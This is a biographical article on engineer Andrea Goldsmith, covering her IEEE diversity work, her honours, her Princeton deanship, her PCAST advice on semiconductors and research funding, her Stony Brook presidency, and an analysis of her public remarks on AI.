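In 2016 José Moura, the vice president for the technical societies, appointed her to chair a temporary committee on women and under-represented groups. (Her CV puts the start a year earlier.) In its report to the IEEE (2016) that November, the committee reported that women had won nine medals and 19 technical field awards, the tier below medals, in the organisation's history. Eight of the 16 medals and 21 of the 29 field awards had never gone to a woman. The table shows the four most recent years, when the IEEE gave about nine medals and 30 field awards a year.

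| Award year | Medals won by women | Field awards won by women |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 |
| 2015 | 2 | 1 |
| 2016 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 |

Women therefore won about 5% of these awards. They made up 13% of the electrical engineering workforce and 16% of professors in the field, but major awards usually go to senior people, and women were only 7.8% of the IEEE's senior members.

Women seem to have been held back more by a lack of nominations than by selection. Between 2011 and 2015, they were 4% to 6% of nominees for field awards and 1% to 7% of nominees for medals. In 2015, half of the medals and two-thirds of the field awards had no female nominees. In the four years in the table, women won 4% of the field awards and 8% of the medals. There is no sign in these very small numbers that women did worse than men once nominated, though selection could still have been biased if only exceptional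 women were nominated. On this evidence, Goldsmith's search for more nominees was probably a better remedy than teaching selection committees about bias, unless the teaching also changed whom people nominated.

The committee also warned that the IEEE was "losing women members". The number of women members had nearly doubled between 2013 and 2015, so "losing" can only refer to their share, which fell at each grade, from 30.3% of student members to 4.4% of Fellows, the highest grade. The report wrongly gives women's share of graduate student members as 8.8%. Its own counts, 6,144 women out of 30,255, make 20.3%. The sharpest fall therefore comes between graduate student members and full members, of whom 8.7% were women, and not before graduate school. Goldsmith's slides repeated the error three years later.

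### What the committees changed

The temporary committee first asked for a permanent one to be created. The board that oversees the technical societies agreed within months, according to the IEEE Information Theory Society's *IEEE TAB Diversity and Inclusion Initiatives* (2017), and Goldsmith became chair of the new committee. By 2019 the committee had obtained diversity figures from 20 of the 46 societies and councils. It also listed among its achievements a code of conduct for conferences and a rule recommending that committees have a diverse membership.

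In February 2019 the IEEE's board of directors set up another temporary committee, on diversity, inclusion and professional ethics, and Goldsmith again served as chair. The US National Academies had recently reported on sexual harassment in science, engineering and medicine. According to The Institute, three IEEE presidents had written a letter responding to an article about the findings that appeared in the IEEE's magazine, *Spectrum*.

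Goldsmith argued that ethics belonged with diversity because harassment and exclusion drive members away. The IEEE already had codes of ethics and conduct, but few members knew about them. She called the IEEE's procedures for reporting and judging violations "woefully inadequate", saying that people seldom reported anything and those who did risked retaliation. According to The Institute's *Diversity Committee's First Step* (2019), the new committee planned to merge the various codes into one, rework the complaints process from first report to appeal, and consider appointing an ombudsperson. Outsiders can count award winners much more easily than they can tell whether complainants fared better afterwards.

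Changes to the awards came sooner. Hutchinson (2020), the president of the IEEE's robotics society, reported in *IEEE and RAS Diversity and Inclusion Initiatives* that by the end of 2020 selection committees for various awards had compulsory training in implicit bias and revised guidelines on their own diversity, and that the IEEE had a "Diversity Dashboard" for its data. The Marconi Society credits Goldsmith's leadership with the IEEE's first diversity statement. The statement, reproduced by the IEEE Systems Council, commits the organisation to a culture that "welcomes, engages, and rewards all who contribute". The board later made its committee permanent, and Goldsmith was the founding chair in 2022–2023.

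Goldsmith told The Institute that four women received IEEE medals and recognitions in 2019. In the Marconi Society's undated interview *Digging Into Diversity, Inclusion and Ethics*, she said five. Both interviews mention nine winners from abroad, so they probably refer to the same year and count slightly different sets of honours. Both numbers are above the highest in the table, three.

She was less consistent about the cause. In The Institute she said she did not know "if there is a direct correlation" with the guide on bias, but in the other interview she said the guide had led to the result. The first answer is safer, because if women win two awards a year on average, chance alone will produce five or more in a year about once in 19 years, and four or more about once in seven. Hutchinson's evidence is a little better because it includes nominations. Both the 2020 class of Fellows and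 the pool of nominees had more women than any before them.

Some colleagues told Goldsmith that the real problem was the "pipeline", since few women study engineering. She replied that this explains only part of the gap, and cited research that nearly 40% of women with engineering degrees leave the profession or never enter it. Without a matching figure for men, this does not show that women are more likely to leave. She also cited an IEEE survey that bears more directly on how women are treated. Over 70% of the women who responded had seen a male colleague asked questions that should have gone to the women themselves.

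She also had to answer the worry that standards would fall. She said the criteria would stay the same and every member would get "a fair shot" at meeting them. Her 2016 committee argued that the IEEE needed another body in addition to its existing group, Women in Engineering, because that group had little contact with the technical societies and only 12% of attendees at its main conference were academics or students.

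The committees could do less about race. In 2016 the IEEE collected no data on members from ethnic minorities, and Goldsmith later asked how one would define an under-represented group in China. The measurable results therefore concern gender and, to a lesser extent, geography.

### Prizes and academies

The US National Academy of Engineering elected Goldsmith in 2017 for her contributions to adaptive and multi-antenna wireless communications. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her the same year, Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering in 2022, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in 2024.

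Goldsmith won the Marconi Prize in April 2020 for "pioneering contributions to the theory and practice of adaptive wireless communications". She was the first woman to receive it in its 45 years, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Incoming SEAS Dean Andrea Goldsmith becomes first woman to receive Marconi Prize* (2020). The judges consider practical impact and entrepreneurship as well as science, so her companies counted along with her papers. The prize was worth $100,000, and WIA Report's *Andrea Goldsmith Is the First Woman to Earn the Highest Honor* (2020) reported that she would give the money back to start an endowment for technology and diversity projects. She had been on the Marconi Society's board since 2015 and has chaired its prize committee since 2020, presumably starting after her own award.

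The National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted her in 2024 for adaptive beamforming in multi-antenna Wi-Fi. Beamforming adjusts the signals from several antennas so that they reinforce one another toward the receiver. Engineers had used adaptive beamforming in other systems for decades, so the credit must be for bringing it to Wi-Fi. She holds 38 patents.

Goldsmith then received two IEEE medals. The James H. Mulligan Jr. Education Medal, which the IEEE (2024) awards for a career of contributions to education, recognised her teaching, mentoring and textbooks. The Mildred Dresselhaus Medal, which she received in 2025, is awarded for technical work of great impact in the IEEE's fields. In *Andrea Goldsmith Honored with the Dresselhaus Medal*, Harms and Schultz attributed her award to three decades of work on the theory and practice of wireless links.

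In July 2026 Goldsmith was named winner of the 2027 Claude E. Shannon Award, the Information Theory Society's highest honour. The society gives it for "consistent and profound contributions to the field of information theory", as quoted in Stony Brook University's *News and Announcements*. Of all her honours, this one is the best evidence of how specialists regard the capacity results described earlier, because they give it for theory alone. The society does know her well, though, since she was its president in 2009 and chaired the committee for this same award that year.

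### Dean of engineering at Princeton

Goldsmith was dean of Princeton University's School of Engineering and Applied Science from September 2020 to August 2025. Her CV describes the period as the largest and fastest expansion in the school's history. Much of the expansion she oversaw was already planned. Before she started, she told Communications of the ACM that Princeton was enlarging its engineering faculty by almost 50%, putting up new buildings for every engineering department, and setting aside another part of the campus for entrepreneurship and ties with industry.

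The table uses figures from Princeton University's *Dean of Engineering Andrea Goldsmith to become president of Stony Brook University*. Princeton gave the totals for early 2025 and the percentage increases, and the approximate starting figures are calculated from those.

| | At the start | Early 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 147 | 189 | 29% |
| Doctoral students | 648 | 849 | 31% |
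| Undergraduates | 1,499 | 1,829 | 22% |
| Sponsored research per year | $73 million | $90 million | 24% |

According to her CV, the faculty grew from 150 to 200 between autumn 2020 and autumn 2024, a rise of 33%. Harms and Schultz (Schultz works at Princeton) put the rise at 21%. The three figures may use different dates or definitions of faculty, but Princeton's is the most precise, and the CV's numbers appear to be rounded. A 50% increase on Princeton's starting figure of 147 would be about 220, so by that count the school had achieved a little under three-fifths of the planned growth, compared with two-thirds by the CV's count.

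Most of the 25% increase in research money reported in the CV was inflation, since US consumer prices rose by about a fifth over the same period. Research spending per professor fell slightly even before adjusting for inflation, from roughly $495,000 to $476,000, perhaps only because the newest professors had not yet had time to win large grants. Teaching kept pace with the growth, since the number of undergraduates per professor fell from about 10.2 to 9.7.

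Goldsmith was more personally involved in the school's new institutes and programmes. Princeton calls her "instrumental" in establishing the Omenn-Darling Bioengineering Institute, and according to her CV, she secured funding for it. She also raised money for the Center on Decentralization of Power through Blockchain Technology and became its co-director. As its name indicates, the centre was concerned with society as well as with blockchain itself, a technology for keeping a shared record across many computers without a central authority.

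She also co-directed NextG, the initiative closest to her own research. It is a partnership between companies and Princeton researchers working on future networks. Princeton credits her with helping to establish research initiatives in robotics and artificial intelligence, and with starting Design for Impact, a programme for new ventures that address social problems.

Goldsmith also worked with the New Jersey governor's office on innovation, helped bring the start-up accelerator HAX to the state, and helped set up a statewide AI hub at Princeton. While she was dean, Princeton built two of the large engineering buildings it had planned before her arrival. They were due to open in October 2025, two months after she left.

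## White House adviser and president of Stony Brook, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021, a year after becoming a dean at Princeton, Goldsmith joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to PCAST's *Letter to the President on Future Opportunities for Science and Technology* (2025), the council is the only group from outside the federal government whose job is to advise the president and the White House on science, technology and innovation policy. Its members come from universities, companies and non-profits. The council can only make recommendations. Small working groups draft its reports, and the full council votes on them in public.

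Goldsmith had advised the government before joining PCAST. Her CV on the Stony Brook University website lists three National Research Council committees between 1996 and 2012, two of them on wireless technology, and four years on a National Science Foundation advisory committee for computer science. At PCAST she co-chaired a working group on the vibrancy of fundamental research and an exploratory group on US competitiveness in technology and innovation, and she was a member of the working group on semiconductors.

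Her membership ended with the Biden administration in January 2025, although her CV still lists it as current. The council sent President Biden a farewell letter on 15 January. Eight days later President Trump ordered the creation of a new council, as recorded in the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025).

### Advice on the chip industry

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside federal money to rebuild the American semiconductor industry, including $11 billion for research and development. PCAST's semiconductor group, led by Bill Dally of the chip designer Nvidia and Lisa Su of its rival AMD, advised on how to spend the $11 billion. The group found that the United States still earned more from semiconductors than any other country but was losing ground in other respects, mainly to Asia.

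The council approved the group's report on 7 September 2022 and published it on 20 September (PCAST, 2022). Most of its ten recommendations concerned a new National Semiconductor Technology Center, which government, industry and universities would run jointly. The table condenses the recommendations from PCAST's (2022) slides for the meeting.

| | Recommendation | Amount or deadline |
|---|---|---|
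| 1 | Set up the centre as an independent body, with one board for it and for a related programme on chip packaging | End of 2023 |
| 2 | Build facilities for making prototypes in different parts of the country | Up to six groups of institutions |
| 3 | Create a national training network with better teaching laboratories and more faculty | About $1 billion over five years |
| 4 | Pay for scholarships and research assistantships | About 2,500 a year |
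| 5 | Speed up immigration petitions from people with advanced degrees in the field | – |
| 6 | Start an investment fund for start-ups | About $500 million, by the end of 2023 |
| 7 | Develop a "chiplet" platform | End of 2025 |
| 8 | Fund a national research agenda | 30–50% of the centre's annual funding |
| 9 | Set grand challenges in computing power, simpler chip design and the life sciences | – |
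| 10 | Publish federal spending on semiconductors and measure progress | Every year from 2023 |

The chiplet platform was meant to help start-ups, which struggle to enter the industry because a new chip costs so much to develop. Much of that money goes on parts that vary little between products, such as memory and input/output circuits. The platform would supply these parts ready-made, so a start-up would design only the small chip that contained its new idea. The computing challenge was to build a "zettascale" machine, capable of 10²¹ operations a second, a thousand times as many as the leading supercomputer of the time.

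At the September meeting, William Press, another council member, raised the main objection, which was that some people in the industry thought research would do more for manufacturing, and for competition with China, if the money went to a few big companies. Dally replied that big companies would spend too much effort on fine-tuning existing processes. According to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2022), Goldsmith agreed, saying that big companies tend to focus on the near term, whereas academics working with industry could do groundbreaking research that looks a decade ahead. As a dean of engineering she had a stake in this answer, but Dally and Su, who both worked for large chip companies, gave much the same one.

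She also spoke up for community colleges, which offer two-year courses and train many of the industry's technicians. She called them one of the nation's gems because they are affordable, exist all over the country and can bring a wider range of people into the workforce. She worried that some lack teachers with enough expertise in semiconductors, a gap the report's training proposals were meant to fill. She had taught at a community college herself, spending a term at Laney College in Oakland in 1990 while she was a graduate student.

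In its farewell letter, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025), PCAST told Biden that the government had put the council's advice on semiconductors and biomanufacturing into practice through "prototyping hubs, defined goals, and expanded coalitions". The council was assessing its own work, almost a year before the deadline for the chiplet platform.

### Intel and other company boards

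Goldsmith joined the board of the chipmaker Intel in September 2021, the same month she joined PCAST. Her CV lists her as a member of the board's audit committee and its corporate governance and nominating committee. An Intel executive, Ann Kelleher, also belonged to PCAST's semiconductor group. PCAST's list of the group's members gives one affiliation per person, and Goldsmith's is Princeton University. The list does not record disclosures, so it does not show whether she declared her Intel seat or stayed out of any discussion.

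Her official Stony Brook University biography lists two current company board seats, at Intel and at Crown Castle, which owns mobile phone towers. She joined Crown Castle's board in October 2017. Her CV also lists her as a current board member of the medical device maker Medtronic, since March 2019, and as chair of its science and technology committee. That entry may be out of date, as the CV's information about PCAST is. The CV also lists a seat since 2021 on the technical advisory board of Encharge, a chip start-up.

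### Public money for research

In November 2024 the council debated a letter urging Biden to prioritize research in his budget negotiations with Congress. Federal research spending had stalled at about $200 billion a year, and the non-defence part had fallen from $101 billion to an estimated $91 billion. Several members warned that China was spending more and more. According to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting* (2025), Goldsmith instead emphasized people, saying that federal money for basic research had been critical for attracting and keeping the best scientists and engineers from around the world, and that it also sustained the country's start-ups.

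Her own career fits that argument. According to her CV, she led or co-led government grants totaling more than $70 million, and she founded two companies in the field those grants supported. She has also benefited from the spending she was defending. The council approved the letter unanimously.

She did raise China later in the same meeting, when the council reviewed a programme that tracks federal spending on networking and information technology by category. She asked whether better categories would have revealed that national investment had been waning for a decade or two, and whether the decline had put the country at a disadvantage against China. From the reply, she seems to have meant investment in wireless technology and quantum computing. Press, who had co-led the review, answered that the old categories had covered these subjects, but that her question was a good example of what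 a fresh look at the categories should examine. He did not address the point about China.

At the council's last meeting, on 10 January 2025, members discussed "moonshots", large research efforts planned by the government, such as the Manhattan Project. Goldsmith said that for a moonshot to work, it should inspire the next generation of scientists and engineers, and its success should be visible and easy to measure. She said the government must also choose the area and name the institutions that will contribute. She admitted that this could be hard politically, but said that "if you're not willing to pick, you cannot galvanize people and researchers" (Zhang, 2025, *Biden's PCAST Offers Parting Ideas on S&T Opportunities*).

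This seems to conflict with the semiconductor report, which called for a broad range of institutions to take part. The two positions are compatible if breadth suits research where nobody knows which idea will succeed, and concentration suits a project with a fixed goal. She did not draw that distinction in the remarks Zhang reported, and the council's farewell letter does not discuss her advice about choosing institutions.

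Her example of a moonshot was reversing climate change, for instance by reaching net zero emissions or lowering the Earth's temperature by 2050. Both targets are measurable, but a government that took her advice would have to choose between them. Net zero would roughly stop further warming, while lowering the temperature would mean removing greenhouse gases already in the air or reflecting sunlight.

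### President of Stony Brook

Stony Brook appointed Goldsmith its seventh president in February 2025, and she started on 4 August. She had already advised the president of Arizona State University, from 2018 to 2020, on creating an institute of technology there. At Stony Brook she is also responsible for a large health system. She co-chairs the company that manages Brookhaven National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, and she chairs the New York Climate Exchange, a partnership that is building a centre for climate solutions on Governors Island in New York City.

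In September 2025, a month after Goldsmith arrived, Governor Kathy Hochul announced $300 million for a Quantum Research and Innovation Hub at Stony Brook. Goldsmith's official biography lists the money among the achievements of her first year, but the state probably began preparing a grant that large before she took office. The grant is a good example of what she had recommended in January, since the state picked one field and one institution.

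She set out her plans in her first State of the University address on 29 September 2025. Stony Brook Medicine's *Accelerating Excellence and Impact* (2025), the institution's own account, reports that she wanted more students and faculty, new buildings, a new hospital at the Southampton campus and a larger presence in New York City. She also mentioned a research centre planned for the campus with the state's development agency and onsemi (formerly ON Semiconductor), which had bought Quantenna.

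Goldsmith, who went to public schools and a public university, described the job as a chance to give back to public education. More than 40% of Stony Brook's undergraduates receive Pell Grants, the federal aid for students from poorer families. The share who graduate within four years has risen by 21 percentage points since 2014. She said this meant 5,500 more students finishing on time and an economic benefit of about $430 million, with some $75 million saved on a fifth year of tuition and fees and $350 million in extra earnings.

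The earnings figure is about $64,000 per student, equivalent to each of them going straight into a job at that salary instead of spending another year at university. That is optimistic for new graduates as a group, although students who would otherwise have needed more than one extra year, or dropped out, would have gained more. The improvement happened under her predecessors.

Her longer-term plan is ASPIRE 2035, which she was still developing in 2026. Its six aims are to speed up discovery, improve education and access to it, raise the university's global standing, make the region more prosperous, rethink medicine and health, and put the university on a sound long-term footing. The summary in her official biography gives no figures for any of these aims. By her own standard for a moonshot, the plan will need some measurable goals, and perhaps she will need to choose among the six aims.

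### What she has said about AI

In April 2024 PCAST approved a report on the use of AI in scientific research. The physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao led the group that wrote it. The group wanted AI to assist scientists without replacing them. It also wanted independent checks on AI's output, and shared computing power and data.

In the discussion, Goldsmith asked how universities and individual researchers without enough computing power could benefit, according to PCAST's minutes, *Public Meeting* (2024). Tao pointed to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that provided computing time from donated resources, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft said that it gave priority to regions with little computing of their own. Goldsmith replied that writing a proposal for computing time can itself be difficult, which might defeat the purpose. Tao suggested offering pre-trained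 scientific models, which would take far less computing to use, but he called this a longer-term goal.

She had also attended the council's sessions on AI in May 2023, where the speakers included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting* (2023), leave out what the members said in discussion.

As president of Stony Brook, Goldsmith leads a university that already has some of the shared computing she had asked about. It belongs to Empire AI, a state consortium that gives researchers access to a supercomputer in Buffalo. Partnerships under Empire AI extend to community colleges, according to Stony Brook's parent system, the State University of New York (SUNY, 2026). Stony Brook's AI Innovation Institute also predates her presidency.

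The institute helped organise a two-day symposium on AI at Stony Brook in April 2026, during the week of Goldsmith's inauguration. She opened it by welcoming ways of "responsibly accelerating and integrating AI" into research and teaching. On 14 April she joined a panel on AI and national competitiveness with Kristen Ellis of the Department of Energy and the futurist Jamie Metzl.

Goldsmith told the audience that people are captivated by AI because "it talks back to you and it sounds human", but that it is not human. She also said that how far AI will encroach on human intelligence is "a philosophical question that we don't have the answer to", according to SBU News' *Panel Ponders the Global Race for AI Advantage and National Competitiveness*.

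She was equally cautious about forecasts. Nobody knows where AI will be in two years, she said, let alone five or ten. Optimists expect machines to take every job within a decade, and sceptics expect them to do little more than a computer does today. Since the sceptics are already wrong, she argued, "reality is somewhere in the middle". Her statement that nobody knows is easier to defend than this conclusion, which does not follow. The optimists could still be right, and she gave no reason for ruling that out.

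Goldsmith's one proposal for making AI safer was to have it police itself. Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook's SUNY AI Symposium Catalyzes New York's AI Future* (2026) reports her argument that people cannot keep up with how fast AI is evolving, "so we need to build self-policing into this technology". SBU News adds that she wanted this to cover ethics and bias, but neither account explains how it would work.

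Press had given PCAST a small example in 2024. He asked a language model to write a program that analysed census data, then asked how he could check the results for bias, and it wrote another program to check them. Such a program can catch some errors, but a model that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake in its check. Greene and Tao's group had asked for outside verification for AI used in science, and Tao recommended pairing AI with tools that check mathematical proofs independently. Goldsmith did not say that self-policing should replace such checks.

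Her premise, that people cannot keep up, could also be a reason to develop AI more slowly. Neither account of the symposium records her discussing a slowdown, laws on AI or the danger of people losing control of it, though Metzl raised governance and regulation on the panel.

Her boldest claim was that creativity, vision, instinct, perspective, collaboration, emotion and compassion will be left to people because they are things "AI just cannot do". She was much more cautious elsewhere on the same panel, where she said that the limits of AI are an open philosophical question.

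Results in mathematics soon challenged her claim about creativity. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026). By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when polynomial maps can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. Tao, her former colleague on PCAST, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

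If creativity means producing new and valuable ideas, these results are creative. Goldsmith may have meant something more, such as having an experience or a purpose to express, but then her claim is about what AI is, not what it can do. The results are some evidence about instinct, since finding a promising approach to such a problem takes something like it. They are weaker evidence about vision, because mathematicians had posed both problems decades earlier. They are no evidence about perspective, collaboration, emotion or compassion.
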